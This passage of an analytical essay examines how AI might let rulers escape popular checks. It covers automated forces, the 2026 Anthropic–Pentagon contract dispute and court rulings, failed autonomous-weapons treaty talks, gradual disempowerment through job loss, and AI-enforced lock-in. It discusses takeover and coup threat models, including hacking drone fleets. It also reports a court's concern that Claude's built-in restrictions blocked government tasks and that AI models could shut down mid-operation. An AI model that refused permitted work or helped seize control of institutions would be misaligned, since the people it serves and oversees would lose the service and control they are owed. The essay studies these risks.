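Automated forces can also fail or be captured. A fleet of drones running one program could stop as suddenly as the computers did in the CrowdStrike failure, which for a ruler would be much like every unit refusing orders at once. Using several suppliers would reduce this risk but give more people leverage over the ruler. An opponent who hacked the system might capture the whole force without persuading a single soldier. This would help democrats only if they were the hackers, and Forethought's researchers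 list hacking among the ways to stage a coup.

Rebels can use cheap drones too. In Myanmar, drones helped rebels capture army bases in late 2023, but the army then obtained more drones and jammers and won back some of the ground. In Syria, rebels who flew attack drones overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Much of his army had also stopped fighting, so his fall is at least as much an example of defection as of new weapons.

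I would not put much weight on rebel drones as a substitute for defection.

In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, violent campaigns succeeded half as often as nonviolent ones, and foreign support made a significant difference to the violent campaigns. Under a world government, rebels would have no foreign supplier. Drones make it easier for both sides to kill, which may leave a city that nobody controls, an outcome closer to collapse than to liberation.

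### How much automation would close the route

The answer depends on whose refusal could still stop the ruler.

| What machines can do | Whose refusal still matters |
|---|---|
| Find and strike targets, with people operating and repairing them (late 2026) | Soldiers, operators, repair crews, factory workers |
| Control a city for months, with people maintaining them | Technicians, suppliers and whoever controls the software |
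| Also repair, power and manufacture themselves | Whoever controls the software |
| All of this, with software that only the ruler can change | Nobody's, unless the AI itself refuses |

The automation in the second row would be enough to defeat scattered refusals like those in Beijing. Only the automation in the last row would completely prevent people from stopping a government by refusing its orders, and nothing in Ukraine comes close to it. What is missing is mostly mundane, such as robots that can replace a motor in the rain or keep a power station running.

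Svolik's proportions give a rough idea of how much each step would help a ruler. Suppose a leader has a 5% chance of losing power each year, divided among the causes as in his data. Machines that defeated uprisings and public pressure, but left him dependent on insiders, would lower that to about 4%. If they also ended his dependence on insiders, it would fall to about 0.6%, though he would still die eventually. The causes overlap, since generals often move against a ruler when crowds are already in the streets, so the first step would probably help him more than this estimate suggests.

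Surviving one revolt is much easier than preventing revolts from ever succeeding. The Chinese leadership needed obedient troops for one night in June 1989, and then had decades to rebuild the army's loyalty. A ruler with a warehouse of armed drones and a few hundred trusted technicians might get through such a night without an army. To rely on machines for a thousand years, he would need them to keep working and stay under his control after those technicians and the factories were gone, and through every software change, including changes made by people who had come to want him removed.

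## The 2026 disputes over limits on military AI

A ruler who wanted machines that never refuse an order would need a supplier, and companies or other governments might try to stop him. In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic tried to limit what the US military could do with its models, and about a hundred governments tried to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Both efforts were a kind of balancing feedback, since growing military power provoked attempts to restrain it. By December, neither had changed what armed forces could lawfully do.

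### The demand for "any lawful use"

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic let the agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

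That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (as the administration now calls the defence secretary), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

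Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or force it to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest. Together, the threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

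Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made a deal with the Pentagon, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

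### Who should decide

The Pentagon had a good argument, whatever one thinks of its methods. Voters can remove a president and Congress can stop funding a war, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's executives. According to Michael, the company's leaders expected at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. No commander would want to depend on that call during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

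A company that can veto the use of its AI for surveillance could also veto its use in defending an ally. Forethought's researchers worry about the power of executives who control the most capable AI, and a veto over an army would give them that kind of power.

Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. On this view, the two bans were ordinary terms of sale, and a buyer who disliked them could go elsewhere. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The lawsuits were about whether it could also punish Anthropic.

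### What the law leaves open

A contract that allows "any lawful use" of AI protects people only as far as the law does, and American law has a large gap for data that the government buys. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. But many phone apps record where people go, and brokers sell the records. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office in 2021 that it bought such data, including from phones inside the United States, and that it didn't think the ruling required a warrant for purchases. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close the gap, but it did not pass the Senate.

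Brokers usually sell location data with a device number instead of a name. That offers little privacy, because a phone that spends every night at one address and every working day at another probably belongs to whoever lives and works at those addresses. An AI model could identify the person, add their purchases, public posts and court records, and write a summary. Under the agency's reading of the law, none of these steps would require a warrant, even though the summary might reveal more than the phone records in the 2018 case did.

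Until recently, this kind of surveillance stayed small because it took so much labour. If an analyst needs an hour to compile a file on one person, a yearly file on each of 340 million Americans would take about 200,000 full-time analysts, as many people as the Chinese government sent to watch Xinjiang's residents. At ten cents a file, software could do the same work for $34 million. These rates are invented, and the files would contain many mistakes. But the same law applies to one file as to all of them, so if the cost fell, a minor gap in the law could allow mass surveillance without any change in the rules.

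The Pentagon could fairly reply that closing the gap is Congress's job. Anthropic's ban wouldn't have closed it, since agencies could still buy the data and analyse it with another company's model.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge each use in a different court. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Bot Mutiny's news report *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion.

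| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, first enacted in the defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
| Bad intent | Required | Not required |
| Actions reviewed | The designation, the ban across government and the order to contractors | Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
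| Reason for the government's action | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice | The government had to give it first | Giving it afterwards was enough |

One designation fell and the other stood because the two laws use different definitions. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, which is nearly the opposite of sabotage, but its motives were irrelevant under the broader law. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

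The difference between the two laws can't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, because the same First Amendment applies in both. Lin was judging a much wider set of penalties, including the order to contractors, for which the government conceded it had no legal basis. Hegseth had announced these penalties in a post accusing Anthropic of "arrogance". The appeals panel considered only the exclusion, which a refused contract term explains more naturally. Still, the same officials took all these actions within a week, so it is hard to believe that their motives changed much between them.

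The courts also emphasised different facts about the technology. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The majority was more concerned with later versions, which Anthropic shapes through training. It said the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

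That fear is reasonable to have about any advanced model, but it is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because the government had conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' models.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She read the 2018 law as covering only deliberate subversion and deceit, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

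On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. After Lin's ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

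The courts restrained the government to some extent. Within a month of Hegseth's and Trump's posts, Judge Lin suspended the penalties at issue in her case, and the government had to produce its evidence, a four-page memo. But in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. If judges defer most to the government in wartime, courts will restrain it least when it has the most reason to expand its use of military AI.

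### A supplier is easier to replace than an army

Like Xu Qinxian, the general who refused to lead his troops into Beijing, Anthropic objected openly and sabotaged nothing. Removing Xu took one night, while the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude. However, the Pentagon could keep using Claude during that time, which an army can't do with soldiers who have gone back to barracks.

A soldier can also see the crowd, so he knows what he is refusing to do, but Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do. Its bans were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing, so it might never have learned of a violation. Training a model to refuse would be more like putting a reluctant soldier in every unit. But on the majority's reading of the 2018 law, a supplier that did this could also face exclusion, however good its motives.

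The main difference is that a ruler facing a huge crowd needs thousands of men to obey him, while a government buying AI needs only one good supplier. Suppose that four companies could do the work and that each has an independent 50% chance of refusing. All four would refuse about 6% of the time. If the fear of punishment cut each company's chance of refusing to 20%, that figure would fall to about 0.2%. Henderson's warning is therefore important even if the Pentagon never designates another company.

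Refusal would be much more effective if it were collective. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, a much weaker step than a strike. If the engineers at every leading company refused a certain kind of work, a government would struggle to replace them, at least until AI could do their jobs. A law binding all suppliers would have a similar effect without anyone having to risk a career. No treaty yet bans autonomous weapons as such, and supporters of one had hoped to start negotiating it in November.

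### Geneva, 16 to 21 November

The conference brought together members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan by Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, for thirty days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft in 2027.

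Support was broad but fell as the commitment became firmer. In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Only about a dozen backed the one-year deadline.

The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, then follows the text as Russia and the United States weakened it. (He clearly favours a treaty.)

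| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 am | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
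| Saturday, 3.30 am | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version of the text shortly before 5 am. Members will work on an instrument but have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) follows the Guardian in calling the outcome a collapse, while Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) describes it less harshly. The talks will continue by consensus, so either Russia or the United States can block binding rules.

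Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would let him agree to any negotiations. Both governments have long argued that existing humanitarian law, which already forbids attacks on civilians, covers autonomous weapons too. It does, but someone has to be responsible for obeying the law, and it is harder to say who that is when no person chose the target.

A consensus rule makes failure likely even without determined opponents. If each of the 128 members had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, at least one would object about 72% of the time. The convention's members still agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before armies used them widely. Few armies thought they needed such lasers, but many now think they need autonomous drones, and the war in Ukraine gives them reason to.

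Even the original proposal might have done little to preserve defection as a way out. The convention applies to armed conflicts, including civil wars, but under a 2001 amendment it excludes riots and similar internal disturbances. A government that used armed drones against its own demonstrators would probably call this a police matter. A ban could still help if it kept armies from buying such drones.

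Løvold thinks supporters should now pursue a treaty elsewhere, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the mine treaty because they fear Russia, so countries may abandon a limit of this kind when they face a serious threat.

These treaties still affected some suppliers in countries that had not joined them. The United States had never accepted the ban on cluster bombs, but Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate. The army still had large stocks of cluster shells, however, and from 2023 it sent some to Ukraine.

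## Mass loss of work, and states that do not need their workers

Most people have a little power over governments and companies, because governments depend on their taxes and companies depend on their work. Engineers, for example, can refuse to build a weapon, but their refusal matters only while somebody needs engineers. This dependence gives the powerful a reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content. If machines did nearly all the work, that reason could disappear without a coup, and perhaps without anyone intending it.

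### Why governments look after people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people keep institutions in line with their interests explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because economies and states have never been able to run without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Such an economy reliably produces things people want, such as coffee, because the people who do the work also do most of the buying.

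States need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law as officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that rulers extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed capable workers and willing soldiers. AI could replace people in all these roles without anyone planning it, because companies that kept their human staff would lose business to those that didn't, and governments that insisted on human officials and soldiers would fall behind their rivals.

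In the milder version of this future, people stay rich through investments or state payments, but less and less of the economy responds to their wishes. In the harsher one, machines outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to be permanent and think it could plausibly end in extinction.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. After AGI, they argue, a government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies and would get no return from educating anyone. Parents might still want human teachers, but nobody with money would have a reason to fund the school. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that seems to afflict many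 countries rich in oil or minerals.

Work gives people power when they can refuse to do it and are hard to replace. Being needed does not protect them by itself. Slave owners in the American South depended on the people they enslaved and still treated them brutally. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and have had few rights, partly because employers could have them sent home. AI could make many workers easy to replace long before it could do every job, and they might lose political power as a result.

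Wages may give little warning of mass job loss. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them.

### Britain's sixty-year wait

The usual precedent for growth that bypassed workers is Britain's industrial revolution. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker with the real wage, which measures what a worker's pay can buy:

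| | Growth in output per worker | Growth in the real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to about half in the middle of the 19th, while the profit share more than doubled, to over 40%. Someone who started work in 1780 would have seen very little of the gains during their working life.

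He argues that the pause ended because investment caught up with the new technology's large need for capital. That need had raised the rate of profit from near 10% to more than 20%, and owners invested much of their profit. By the middle of the century there was enough investment to meet the need, and workers had more equipment, produced more and earned more. Investment raised wages because people still had to run the machines. If AI could run them too, further investment would mostly add machines that compete with workers.

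Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, doubts that the pause was nearly as severe. Using newer estimates of output, he finds that output per worker grew by about 16% and real earnings by about 12% between 1770 and 1820. The gap widened after 1820 but was small again by 1850. Labour's share rose from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and the profit share grew at the expense of landowners' rents.

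Allen and Crafts differ partly because they adjusted wages for different prices. Allen used the prices of what workers bought. Crafts, who was calculating labour's share, used the prices of everything Britain produced, including cotton cloth, which it exported and which was quickly getting cheaper. His method is the right one for labour's share, but cheaper exports didn't help workers buy food.

Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of labour-saving technology badly reducing labour's share of income "must look elsewhere". Even by Allen's estimates, about half of national income still went to labour. This weakens the British precedent for optimists as well as pessimists. If British workers never lost their place in the economy, their later gains can't show that people would recover from losing it.

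The growth of voting rights is hard to interpret for the same reason. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men. Acts in 1867 and 1884 extended it to many working men, and from 1918 nearly all men and most women over 30 could vote. By then workers had unions and rising wages, and Britain had just called up millions of men to fight. Workers gained political power while employers and the army needed them badly, so we can't tell from Britain's history whether they would have gained it otherwise.

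### Governments that live on oil

Oil states are a closer parallel, because oil can make a government rich while employing few people. Political scientists use "rentier state" for a state that gets most of its income this way and so depends little on taxing its people's work. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for differences in income, religion and previous government. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic five years later. Relying on oil as much as Nigeria or Kuwait did was associated with a score about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy. Exports of food and other farm products, which take far more people to produce, showed no such association.

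*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross's review of dozens of later studies, reports that an analysis combining 29 studies found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy. The most consistent finding is the narrower one that oil helps existing autocracies survive. When he wrote, no country with a high oil income had successfully become democratic since 1960. Researchers disagree about whether oil harms countries that are already democracies.

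Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged these findings in 2010. Oil producers may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil, so Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with its own past. The link between oil and autocracy then disappeared or even reversed. (In a footnote to his 2001 article, Ross had reported that the effect of oil lost statistical significance when he used a similar method.)

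Andersen and Ross (2014) reexamined the same data in *The big oil change* and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered democracy since about 1980. During the 1970s, governments in developing countries took control of oil that foreign companies had owned, and their rulers began to receive the profits.

That answer makes sense, because oil can't free a government from relying on taxes while a foreign company keeps the money. But it was offered after the result had gone against the theory, so it is less convincing than a successful prediction. Many of the richest oil autocracies are in the Middle East and North Africa, where other events may have kept rulers in power. Oil probably does help autocrats stay in office, but the effect is more recent and less certain than the word "curse" suggests.

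It is also unclear how oil weakens democracy. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise taxation, arguing that people who pay for a government demand a say in it. Ross's review describes a supporting field experiment in one Indonesian district, where people monitored officials more closely after a treatment concerning taxation, but not after one concerning windfall income. In Ross's earlier study, however, taxation accounted for only about a sixth of oil's effect, and the influence of taxes on democracy faded within two or three years. Oil money can also pay for patronage and police. Researchers had reached no consensus on which of these mechanisms mattered most.

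The effect of oil on democracy seems to be reversible. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had been falling for at least ten years. Ten years after production peaked, 33 of them had become more democratic. The change was larger among the bigger producers.

Drago and Laine point out that AI won't run out as oil does, so this way out might never come. They also expect AI to be worse than oil because it could replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil state still needs. But AI income could disappear for another reason. Oil makes governments rich because it sells for far more than it costs to pump. If many companies sold AI labour at close to cost, they would make little profit for a government to tax. Most of the gains would go to their customers and to the owners of scarce things such as land and energy. AI would resemble oil much more closely if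 a few companies controlled it.

Norway is the standard example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and it has remained a democracy. Drago and Laine stress that it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and that few countries could copy it. Norway is also a weak test of their theory, because its government still needs people to work and pay taxes. By their figures, oil provides only about 30% of its government's revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Timor-Leste may be a better test. Oil and gas money has paid for most of its government's spending, and it has held competitive elections since independence in 2002. But it is a small, young country, so it shows only that a state can depend on oil and gas money and still hold competitive elections.

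### When revolt pays

Autocrats differ in how they treat people they don't need. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had a single ruler for decades afterwards, and both earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty.

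Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they fear losing power. When Oman's sultan took over in 1970, he faced an armed rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to buy support even though he didn't need his subjects' taxes.

A condition from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson helps to show what such a threat is worth. Suppose the poor could seize all of a country's income and share it among themselves, but that the revolt would destroy a fraction μ of it. Let m be the mean income, s the poor's share of the population, and y the income of each poor person. A revolt that was sure to succeed would then pay if

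(1 − μ) × m / s > y.

A revolt in which the poor seize all income leaves them better off if it destroys a smaller share of that income than the rich now hold. Suppose the mean income is 100 and the poor are 80% of the population. A revolt that destroyed nothing would give each of them 125. If they now have 40 each, they gain from revolting as long as it destroys less than 68% of all income. If AI takes their work and their incomes fall to 20, while the mean stays at 100 because the owners of the machines gain what the poor lose, the limit rises to 84%.

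If nothing else changes, loss of work therefore makes revolt more attractive. To stay in power, the rich would have to make bigger concessions or repress people more effectively. The next table extends the example. It assumes that a revolt would destroy half of all income, so each poor person would get 62.5 if it succeeded, and that rebels would end up with nothing if it failed.

| | Poor have 40 each | Poor have 20 each |
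|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to prevent a revolt that is sure to succeed | 22.5 each, or 18% of all income | 42.5 each, or 34% of all income |
| Chance of success above which revolt pays, without any payment | 64% | 32% |

A ruler whose people had lost their jobs would have to spend almost twice as much to prevent a revolt, or halve its chance of success. Halving the chance would be much easier if the automated police and weapons described in the earlier cases worked well. If they cut it to 10%, a revolt would be worth only 6.25 to each poor person, so the ruler could let poor people's incomes fall from 20 to almost that level before they would gain by revolting. When a ruler doesn't need people's work, how poor he can make them depends largely on his power to repress them.

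The condition treats the poor as one person doing a calculation. Real people hesitate because each bears the risk and can't tell who else will join, but they also sometimes revolt in anger when the odds are terrible. The condition also leaves out strikes, which need no weapons. The general strike in Timișoara in 1989 hurt Romania's government because it stopped the city's factories. People without jobs can still gather to protest, but they have no production to stop. Mass loss of work would therefore take away their means of economic pressure while giving them more reason to try revolt.

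Another weakness of concessions, according to Drago and Laine, is that a regime can return to repression once the danger has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson use the same problem to explain why elites in 19th-century Europe extended the vote. A promise of help was worth little once the unrest ended, whereas the vote gave people a lasting way to hold the government to it. A ruler who could keep the chance of revolt low permanently would not need to make such a bargain.

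### What payrolls showed in 2026

All of this assumes that AI will replace most work, which it hadn't come close to doing by 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month and found no widespread job losses. From the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

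Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

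Drago and Laine had predicted this pattern in April 2025 as the first stage of what they call pyramid replacement. Companies stop hiring beginners, then cut more senior jobs layer by layer until few people are left. The payroll data fit the first stage but provide little evidence about the later ones, because the figures so far would look much the same if AI never got beyond beginners' tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive, not as proof that AI caused the gap. Some of the trends began before generative AI, the gap shrinks when they allow for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Fortune (2026) reports that critics pushed back as soon as the paper's first version appeared in 2025. But a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers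 have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. The research is still at an early stage, according to a review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, titled *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*.

Other studies, using different data and methods, have reached a range of results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the main difficulty for all this research is separating the effects of AI from other changes in the economy. Higher interest rates, for example, could have discouraged hiring, but the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, so rates are unlikely to explain all of it. Researchers have begun to compare companies that adopt AI with companies that don't, though the adopters may differ in other ways.

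Even if AI caused the whole American gap, it would be small compared with a mass loss of work. If workers aged 22 to 25 would normally hold a tenth of all jobs, with two-fifths of those jobs in the exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall in that two-fifths would be less than 1% of all employment. Governments also still depend on workers. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money, and in 2022 company taxes provided only 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. Under an intelligence curse, that share would be closer to the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil.

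These figures measure the size of the gap but not how fast it is changing. The gap has widened as AI has improved, and employers may behave very differently once a system can do a whole job instead of parts of one.

### Taxing and sharing the income from AI

A government could replace lost wages by taxing the income from AI, and finding the money is unlikely to be the main difficulty. Suppose workers' income falls from 60 to 10 out of a total of 100, and owners receive the other 90. Replacing the lost 50 would require a tax of about 56% on the owners' income. If automation also doubled total income and workers still received 10, a tax of about 26% would be enough.

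Kulveit and colleagues worry more about how such payments would affect politics. A government that taxes workers needs their cooperation. If people lived on government payments instead, they would depend on the government. It could stop paying anyone who protested, and those people would have no wages to fall back on. Under the revolt condition, the payments would last only as long as somebody could force the government to make them.

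Competition between countries might also discourage them from supporting their people. If that support slowed a country's growth by two percentage points a year, a rival that started out equal and supported nobody would have an economy about 2.7 times as large after fifty years. But a poorer country can survive, as North Korea has for decades beside a far richer South Korea. Competition would put generous countries at a disadvantage, and Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, but this doesn't show that every country would have to abandon its people.

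Broad ownership of AI companies would give people an income by right instead of at an official's discretion. Alaska has done something like this with oil since 1982 by paying almost every resident a yearly dividend from a state fund. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half because the state was short of money, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the cut. The payments have continued, so such a right seems durable, though the amount can shrink. Individually owned shares would probably be safer, since taking property from millions of people is harder to disguise than reducing a payment.

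Owners still need courts and police to protect their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that wealth may not preserve power during rapid change, because England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrialists despite starting from a very strong position. But the aristocrats stayed rich for a long time, which most people would find acceptable.

Drago and Laine would rather spread AI itself, by building tools that make people more productive and giving individuals control of their own systems. That would keep people economically useful for longer, but only while a person with an AI system could do something the system couldn't do as well alone.

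### Votes, and the time left to use them

Pensioners are evidence that people can have influence without being needed. Most no longer work or serve in armies, and they cannot strike. Yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. If states served only those who bring in money, pensions would be much smaller.

Pensioners have allies among younger people, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners are also a minority in countries where everyone else is still needed. If the whole population were in their position, elections would matter only as long as officials and the police obeyed the results. Kulveit and colleagues add that voting could continue but lose much of its meaning if politicians relied on AI for advice and to draft laws that few people could understand. Votes can therefore replace economic need as a source of power only if the ruler does not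 have sole control of the government's machines.

Job losses could also lead people to vote against democracy, much as fear of losing their position drew many Germans to the Nazis. A backlash might instead slow automation or win the public a share of the profits. Jedlička finds this sort of response missing from gradual scenarios. Some pressure is coming from experts. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in a call to prepare for AI's effect on the economy, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

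A wider backlash may be slow to develop because jobs are disappearing as companies stop hiring beginners. Workers who lose their jobs when a factory closes know one another, may have a union and can blame the same employer. The beginners who are never hired don't meet one another and can't strike, while the older workers who could strike have so far lost little.

Older workers would therefore have to act on behalf of others, or out of concern for their own future, while employers still needed their labor. They might use that power to secure a right to a share of AI income, or legal limits on automated police. These protections would have to last long after workers had lost their bargaining power. Any later government could repeal an ordinary law, so the protections would need a means of enforcement that did not depend on that power.

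## Institutions enforced by AI: the case for permanent lock-in

AI might provide such a means of enforcement. A system that no later government could switch off could keep protecting workers' rights after workers had lost their bargaining power, or keep enforcing a dictator's decrees after his death. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the most detailed version of this idea in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that once AGI exists, an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

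They claim that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that AGI exists, that its makers can give it the goals they want, and that one power, or a coalition of the leading powers, can defend the institution against everybody else. Someone might get into that position through a coup of the kind Forethought's researchers describe.

### What it means to lock something in

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if people could not have predicted its long-run state before then, and far fewer long-run states have a realistic chance afterwards. They define global value lock-in similarly. Before it happens, powerful people or machines might come to hold many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others.

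Lock-in is a weaker condition than the word suggests. Suppose two rival countries each have a 50% chance of dominating the world in the long run, and a war raises one country's chance to 95%. The war has largely locked in which country dominates, but that country may change its government many times and may treat people well. For lock-in to be an existential catastrophe, nearly all the remaining outcomes must also be very bad.

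William MacAskill adopts the definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), though he points out that it sets no sharp threshold, since uncertainty can shrink by any amount. He also explains that it doesn't require escape to be impossible, because the rulers of a locked-in society might be able to change it but never want to. *What is lock-in* quotes another definition, which requires some property of the world to be very likely to last for a very long time. That is closer to what most people would mean by the term, but it hardly covers events such as the war above, after which much may still change.

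### A constitution that enforces itself

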